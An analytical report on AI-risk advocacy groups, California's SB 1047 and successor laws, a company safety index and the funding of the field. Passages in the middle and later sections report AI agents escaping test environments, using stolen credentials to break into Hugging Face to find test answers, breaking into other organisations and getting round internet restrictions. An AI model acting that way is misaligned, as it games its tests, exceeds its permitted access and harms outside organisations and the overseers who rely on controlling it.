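Four experts expressed concern about the letter's use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter's first footnote cites a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models. Researchers in that tradition generally think that talk of future superhuman minds draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

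FLI can still argue that the letter changed the debate. The letter certainly got attention, as did the superintelligence statement, which FLI says was covered by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. It is harder to show that this attention led to anything.

Public opinion favours FLI's position, but there is little sign that FLI caused this. Chase Hardin's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, describes a poll of Americans that FLI released with its superintelligence statement. In the poll, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, 64 per cent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. From the last figure, Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".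 That is an overstatement, because the other 95 per cent must include people with no opinion and people who want some regulation but no halt. A single poll also can't show whether anyone changed their mind because of a letter.

The signatories disagree about what they asked for. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the same announcement that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text, however, calls for a prohibition. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law based on it, and MIRI's draft treaty, published a few weeks later, follows the stricter reading.

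The international summit on AI safety held in Britain is the most likely example of a political effect. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in June 2023, a little over a week after the extinction statement. It took place at Bletchley Park in November, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm. The British government also founded its AI Safety Institute that year. Two of the requests in the pause letter were public money for safety research and new bodies with expertise in AI, so Britain did part of what the signatories wanted.

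The timing is consistent with the letters having mattered, but GPT-4 came out a week before the first one, ChatGPT had already made AI a concern for governments, and Sunak had met the heads of the three companies in May. The letters most plausibly influenced the summit's subject. A government worried about AI in 2023 could just as easily have organised a meeting on jobs or copyright, and the extinction statement gave officials a respectable reason to discuss catastrophe instead. This is a guess, since no British document seems to credit either letter with the decision.

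### Lobbying in Brussels and campaigning in the United States

FLI has an office in Brussels and is registered as a lobbyist with both the European Union and the German parliament. In Europe, it lobbied mainly on the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict rules for a program that ranked job applicants, for example. The draft largely left out general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because they have no single use. FLI lobbied for the law to cover them.

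The final law, adopted in 2024, does cover them. Developers have to document how the models work, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model is in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether at a tenth of that level.

FLI therefore got much of what it wanted, and more than any of its letters had obtained from a company. It asked early, which counts in its favour. But ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and after that a law on AI that ignored chatbots would have been hard to defend. Many members of the European Parliament and other campaign groups also wanted general-purpose models included, and FLI's contribution cannot be separated from theirs.

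In the United States, FLI has recently chosen causes with wider appeal. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI regulation. In March the governor of Florida, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. The training and the form have little to do with extinction. The campaign builds support among people who worry more about their children than about superintelligence, which MIRI's news service also tries to do. It could lead to laws that protect teenagers but don't affect the development of frontier AI.

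### Grading the companies

Since 2024 FLI has also published a report card on AI companies. Like NTI's index of countries, it is meant to embarrass those with low scores and give critics something to cite. The latest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI produced it in four steps:

1. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and existential safety.
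2. They sent the companies a survey about things that are not public, such as protection for whistleblowers.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, weighing the indicators as they thought best.
4. FLI averaged the grades and kept each expert's own grades confidential.

Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very advanced AI.

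Small differences between the grades mean little. On the usual American scale a C+ begins at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If all seven experts graded all six areas and the areas count equally, one expert who raised one grade by a full letter would add

1 / (7 × 6) ≈ 0.024

points, about enough to turn OpenAI's C into a C+. The gap between the top three and the failing companies is much too large to explain this way.

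The panel is qualified but hardly neutral. Krueger and Russell are both on it, and on the results page Krueger calls the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". FLI wants governments to prohibit what several of these companies are trying to build. An expert who thinks no company should build superintelligence will struggle to give any of them a good grade for existential safety. This doesn't make the low grades wrong, but a company can fairly say it could not have earned an A.

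It is also unclear whether the grades change what companies do. Fortune (2025) reported that existential safety grades in the previous edition, from December 2025, were all Ds and Fs, so the best company has since improved slightly. Five of the eight companies in that edition answered the survey, which shows that some care about the result. Several companies have published fuller safety plans since then, but FLI attributes this to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

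The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous. Some now say they would pause only if their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

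### The slowdowns of 2026

Three weeks after that edition of the index came out, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, they included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta; and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories feared that AI systems would begin to design their own successors faster than people could understand or control.

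The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down. One policy expert who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. As in May 2023, senior people at AI companies signed a text that left it to others to act. This time, though, they asked for something specific, because a slowdown that nobody can verify would not last.

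The statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that July. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated the more capable of the two, a research prototype.

Two AI companies then paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's models had meanwhile broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* the company said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI went further and suspended most training and tool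 use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this to an agent that had got round a restriction on internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

Executives also became more outspoken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies have outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

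These pauses were much smaller than the joint six-month halt FLI asked for in 2023. Each covered one company, and some covered only part of that company's training. The government also stopped some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer because of export controls.

There is no direct evidence that FLI's advocacy led to the pauses. The companies ignored the 2023 letter for three years and loosened their promises to pause, then paused within weeks of a break-in. Nolan attributes the employees' statement to the break-in and the fear of self-improving AI, and doesn't mention FLI's letters. The incidents would have alarmed any company facing legal and commercial risks, whether or not its staff had read those letters.

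An indirect influence is more likely. The Asilomar principles called for strict controls on self-improving AI in 2017, nine years before the employees raised the same concern. The pause letter also called for a pause that included every major developer and that outsiders could verify, and the employees want tools for something similar. But people who think even briefly about a slowdown tend to arrive at these conditions on their own, because arms control relies on them.

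The best evidence of this influence comes from sceptics, who consider it harmful. In a September 2026 *New York Times* article, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz write that many AI executives and researchers believed in the danger before the technology showed its power. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company and was at Oxford when these ideas took hold there, told them that too many people "interpret all events in light of this story". If he is right, two decades of books, conferences and letters shaped how people in the industry understood the break-in at Hugging Face. Someone who had never heard the story might have seen a serious security failure and fixed the sandbox, but many people at these companies saw an early case of what they had been warned about and asked for a way to stop.

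## The Center for AI Safety and California's AI safety bill

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit in San Francisco that Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. It is best known for its 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which did not commit signatories to any action. The center's separate lobbying organisation then backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed legal duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that keep some of the bill's requirements but drop the strictest ones.

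### The center and its lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety does research, trains newcomers and advises officials and companies. It runs a computing cluster for about 20 outside laboratories, since few universities can afford the chips AI research now needs. According to its *About us* page, about 100 researchers have used the cluster and the center's programmes have produced 170 papers. These figures measure activity rather than results, and some of the researchers would have found computers elsewhere.

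In 2024 researchers from the center and elsewhere published 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test a model for knowledge useful for making biological or chemical weapons or for hacking. They then altered a small open model to remove this knowledge. Its score on the biology questions fell from 64 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while its score on a general test fell by only one point. But other researchers soon found that a little extra training restored much of the knowledge. Anyone who can download a model can undo its safeguards this way, so the bill's drafters had to settle who would be responsible for an altered copy.

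The center is a 501(c)(3) charity (Center for AI Safety, 2025), so it leaves most lobbying to a 501(c)(4) sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Because the two are legally separate, the charity can show that tax-deductible donations did not pay for a lobbying campaign. They look much alike to outsiders, and the fund's press contact for SB 1047 had an email address at the center.

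### What SB 1047 would have required

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are the outside groups that propose or promote it. SB 1047's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Its sponsors were the Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

Under the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the bill covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million. That is ten times the European Union's threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models. At the prices of the time, the two conditions came to much the same thing. An H100 chip running at half speed would need

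10²⁶ / (0.5 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 56 million hours

for such a run, which costs about $112 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $56 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The state could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million would only have risen with inflation.

A developer had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
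2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
3. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

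Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by a cyberattack on infrastructure or by a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

The original developer stayed responsible for altered copies of its model unless someone used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million, to train it further. This mattered most to companies such as Meta that let people download their models. A company can't recall a downloaded file, and the shutdown duty did not require it to, but it still had to consider before release what other people might do with the file.

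Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 per cent for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages or a court order to stop a violation.

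Earlier, tougher versions of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and a false statement to the state could have led to a perjury charge. In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that required reasonable care instead, removed the perjury provision and allowed penalties before any harm occurred only if danger was imminent. The legislature also replaced a proposed regulatory division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes and afterwards said the bill was good on balance.

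### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Opposition grew between the first and final votes even though the bill had become milder.

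*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck (2024)) names OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, also opposed it. The state's Chamber of Commerce thought it would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)). Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 employees of leading AI companies.

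Some opponents questioned Hendrycks's motives. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells safety testing, and stood to gain if the law required audits. He gave up his shares in July 2024. He was also an adviser to Musk's company xAI, which the bill would have regulated along with its competitors.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave two main objections in his message to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, and so applied strict standards to basic functions as well as risky ones. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe but wanted rules based on evidence.

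The first objection looked stronger a few months later, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, because its training had taken about 4 per cent of the bill's threshold. But this is a reason to cover more models while still regulating the biggest ones. The second objection applies better to a program that ranks job applicants than to a model that could help make a virus. The same model may write emails for one customer and answer questions about pathogens for another, so its developer can't treat it as low-risk just because most people use it for email.

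The sponsors and Wiener responded the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised his concerns only when it was too late to change the text. He also said the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety.

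### What the later laws kept

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom also enlisted AI experts to help the state write better rules when he announced the veto. The experts' report came out in June 2025. Wiener then turned a new bill, SB 53, into a transparency bill narrower than the vetoed one, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

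New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three states, and on the text of SB 813, a second California law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | SB 813, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
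| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP with yearly revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Auditors who want state recognition |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
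| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Highest penalty, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | None |
| Start | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, most duties 2028 | Criteria for auditors due May 2027 |

SB 53 uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had called a false comfort, and it too applies regardless of how people use a model. His stated objections therefore don't explain why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047. The more important difference is that SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of the largest companies had already promised to publish such plans, so the new law required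 little new of them. Anthropic endorsed it.

The ban on risky releases failed in New York too. The RAISE Act included the ban when legislators passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators had agreed to replace much of its text with wording from SB 53.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, but weakened its requirements for reporting incidents. SB 1047 covered any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example through a model acting on its own or a serious failure of its controls. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, but the law also covers models that deceive their developers if this shows a materially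 greater catastrophic risk. A company whose AI agents break into another firm's computers could therefore argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to report the incident.

Illinois brought back the outside audit in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though it can't make the fee depend on the result.

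Under SB 813, California will recognise AI auditors that show expertise and independence, but no company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit but not treat it as decisive. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, the non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill and tech trade associations opposed it. The Senate nevertheless approved the final text 37 to 0, which suggests that a law on AI audits is much easier to pass when the audits are voluntary.

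### Political money and the subpoenas

The industry's largest political campaign began after the veto. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It wants one national set of rules instead of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had helped write the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and put $20 million into one in California.

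Supporters of regulation have money too, though less of it for elections. Brad Carson, who had campaigned for the federal law on catastrophic risk, helped start a rival network called Public First that aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but it also sells itself as the careful company, and rules that require more care would cost its competitors more than they would cost Anthropic.

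Among the groups that work on policy all year, the Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. The Center for AI Safety received about $10.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before FTX went bankrupt. Most of this money paid for research, grants and public campaigns, so the sums are not directly comparable with a fund for electing candidates.

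OpenAI also used the courts. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from the company. Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode (formerly Encode Justice), where he was working on SB 53. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to change from a non-profit structure. The subpoena demanded Calvin's private messages about the bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

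OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know why Encode had joined Musk's case and who was funding it. Those are reasonable questions to ask a group that takes part in a lawsuit, and Calvin replied that Musk had nothing to do with Encode. But Kwon's explanation doesn't account for OpenAI's request for messages about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to the company's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI, said publicly that the company's conduct did not look good.

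The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law within weeks, but they may have discouraged smaller groups. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the group after it received a subpoena. A non-profit with a handful of staff may also have to give up other work to respond to a company that is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and can pay lawyers to argue about documents for years.

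### The return of the vetoed provisions in 2026

Newsom reopened the question on 18 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (California Governor's Office, 2026), he told officials to bring forward the work on auditors. He also asked for advice on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and on requiring an emergency "kill switch". *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) traces the kill switch idea to SB 1047.

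In November, a panel of four experts proposed measures that go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). SB 1047 would have required a company to be able to shut its models down but left the decision to the company. The panel would let state officials order a shutdown if the company refused to act. It also recommended compulsory audits, reports within 48 hours and a power to limit the use of AI to design AI.

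The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. None of the panel's proposals is law yet. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly on incident reports and shutdown powers. Wiener, who won Pelosi's old seat in Congress that month, plans to introduce a federal bill.

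### How much SB 1047 changed

SB 53 fairly clearly grew out of the vetoed bill. Both had the same author, two of the three original sponsors also sponsored the new bill, and according to Newsom's order, SB 53 built on the report by the experts he had convened in 2024. He might not have convened them if there had been no bill to veto. New York and Illinois then borrowed heavily from SB 53. The shared threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is weaker evidence of influence, because President Biden had already used that number in an executive order in October 2023.

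The incidents of 2026 can't explain these three laws, because Pritzker signed SB 315, including its audit requirement, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Other explanations remain possible. The European Union had adopted its AI Act in 2024 and Congress had passed nothing comparable, which gave ambitious state politicians an opportunity. Some state would probably have required safety plans by 2027 anyway, but three states might not have adopted such similar rules.

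The incidents explain most of what happened next. Newsom had two years to revive the shutdown rule but did so only after the attacks, when AI companies had also begun to accept outside evaluators. He is also expected to run for president. Wiener said he was glad that his 2024 framework was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". The bill gave officials a detailed text they could return to quickly, but a kill switch is an obvious idea, and they might have thought of it without Wiener.

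SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the attacks. OpenAI could already switch off its own models, and the bill did not set technical standards for test environments. The bill would more likely have helped afterwards, by imposing a firm duty to report and providing a specific law under which to sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta did not have that law when he sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents.

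The Center for AI Safety's own share of the credit is harder to establish. Its Action Fund helped bring SB 1047 to the governor's desk, but Wiener had published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, and two other sponsors also worked on SB 1047. The fund did not sponsor SB 53. Its clearest contribution is to a bill that failed, and it shares any influence that bill had on later laws with at least Wiener and the two other sponsors.

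## Donors, independence and the critics

A few very rich people pay for most of the work on catastrophic risk, and many of them made their money in technology. The biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give mainly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to work with more donors. For most of its history it had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", the couple's foundation, according to *The Story Behind Our New Name*.

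Organisations that depend on so few donors may hesitate to criticise them, and some of these donors own shares in the AI companies that their grantees are supposed to scrutinise. Other critics object to the field's moral outlook, its intellectual origins, its effect on public debate and its use of numbers.

### Who pays, and how much

Nobody seems to publish a total for funding across all catastrophic risks. The best figures cover AI safety and come from a guide for grant applicants, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The table adds Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity. Its programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics.

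| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Founders Pledge | 11 | Not known |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | 100 |
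| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
| Total | 577 | 1,852 |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 71 per cent of the money in 2025, though not all of that came from Moskovitz and Tuna. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation directed over $1 billion to all causes that year, including more than $200 million from other donors. If the same split held for AI, the couple gave about 57 per cent of the $577 million total. That total is about 7 per cent of the US National Science Foundation's 2026 budget, which Griffin (2026) puts at $8.75 billion.

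The 2026 column is less reliable. Some money appears in it twice, because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion looks too high. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a promise of $1 billion to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Unless some of GiveWell's $1 billion is paid after this year, the remaining $1 billion has to cover farm animals, housing and scientific research as well as catastrophes.

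Much less money goes to risks other than AI. An analysis on the EA Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, found that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity. The fund recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, the food resilience group that had relied on it for most of its income. Founders Pledge concentrates on relations between the great powers. Its *Reducing global catastrophic risks* lists $250,000 to start a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts, and $400,000 to study how governments could end a nuclear war that had already begun. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists an $80,000 grant in October 2026 for work on how a conflict in space could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. By comparison, Coefficient's largest AI grant of 2026 was $160 million.

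### How two of them choose grants

Coefficient's leaders pick causes that they consider important, neglected and possible to make progress on. They try to divide the budget so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in one fund as in any other. Specialists in each fund then look for grantees, invite proposals or, where no suitable organisation exists, recruit someone to start one. A staff member investigates the proposal and makes the case for it, senior colleagues approve it, and Good Ventures or another donor pays.

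The system can support people whom nobody else would. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a side project by Stanford students who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work in the field. A few specialists therefore strongly influence which ideas get staff and salaries.

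The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads the judgement among more people. Jaan Tallinn funds it, and in 2026 Moskovitz joined him, covering $29 million of the main round to Tallinn's $34 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and Manifund describe the steps:

1. An applicant asks for a quick "speculation grant". About 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away like this, and a grant from any of them guarantees the applicant a place in the next round.
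2. Around a dozen part-time recommenders declare their conflicts of interest and study the applications.
3. For each applicant, every recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows.
4. The recommenders discuss their views and adjust the curves.
5. The funder (in 2025, Tallinn alone) enters similar curves for how much to rely on each recommender, and software calculates the grants.
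6. The funder can change the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender has $250,000 to distribute. She rates the first dollar to organisation A at 10 points and the first dollar to organisation B at 5, and thinks the value of further money falls steadily to zero at $200,000 for each. The software gives the first $100,000 to A, which brings the value of A's next dollar down to 5 points, the same as B's first. It then splits the remaining $150,000 so that A ends up with $150,000 and B with $100,000. Another dollar to either would then be worth 2.5 points.

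Each recommender has separate influence over the money, so one enthusiast can get a project funded that the others think little of. In 2025 the fund had a main panel and two smaller panels, one for projects about freedom and one for projects about fairness. The main panel recommended $46,000 for MIRI, and the three people on the freedom panel recommended $1.56 million for it. Two of the six main panellists, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and could not fund it. This way of allocating money is good for unusual ideas but worse for projects that might do harm, because the money comes from whoever is most optimistic about them. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

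Recommenders also have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has done the job three times, worked well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that relying on rules of thumb was "inevitable" (Mowshowitz, 2025).

### What happened when FTX collapsed

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. The fund's whole staff resigned on 10 November, warning that it probably could not honour many of its promises. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next day. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

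Some grantees had hired people or signed leases because they expected money that never arrived. Others had already spent their grants but might have to return them, because American bankruptcy law sometimes lets administrators recover payments that a failed company made before it collapsed. Effective Ventures, the legal entity for several effective altruist groups, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The administrators also went to court to get records of the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received.

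Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees left without funding, but also raised its standards for new grants because it expected the field to have less money. The collapse therefore made the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. It also damaged trust. *TIME* reported in 2023 that several leading effective altruists had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier.

Coefficient Giving says that its top grantees often want only a minority of their funds to come from a single source, and admits that other donors could correct its "blind spots". If an organisation limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures, so small donors have more influence than their share of the money suggests.

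### Donors who own shares in AI companies

In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic, also invested. FTX put in about $500 million a year later, and its administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying its customers. Three of the funders in the table have therefore been connected to Anthropic through their money or their donors.

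There have also been personal connections. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife joined MATS in December. It is better to disclose these connections than not to, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

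Tallinn's grants don't fit the suspicion that AI investors prefer to fund technical research because they would lose money if governments banned the most advanced systems. He has given money to MIRI, which wants to shut down the kind of development Anthropic does, and his published priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. The more likely problem is that people who invest in a company, socialise with its founders and fund its former colleagues may sincerely overrate its good intentions.

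The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest, since it owns a large part of OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to spend about $250 million on AI safety in 2026, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants or provided a way to apply for them.

Far more money of this kind may be coming. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public, which would let their founders and staff give away part of their holdings. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates the charitable assets at $370 billion, which would provide about $37 billion a year if the owners gave away a tenth annually. Smith reports that Anthropic's executives favour Coefficient, though Berger told him that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

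The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points to the danger in this. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Redwood depends on Coefficient for funding. If grants like Redwood's come from AI shares in future, a crash in their price would cut the budget for inspecting AI companies, perhaps when inspection matters most. There would be more to inspect if a serious accident caused the crash, but less if the cause was AI turning out to be less capable than investors hoped.

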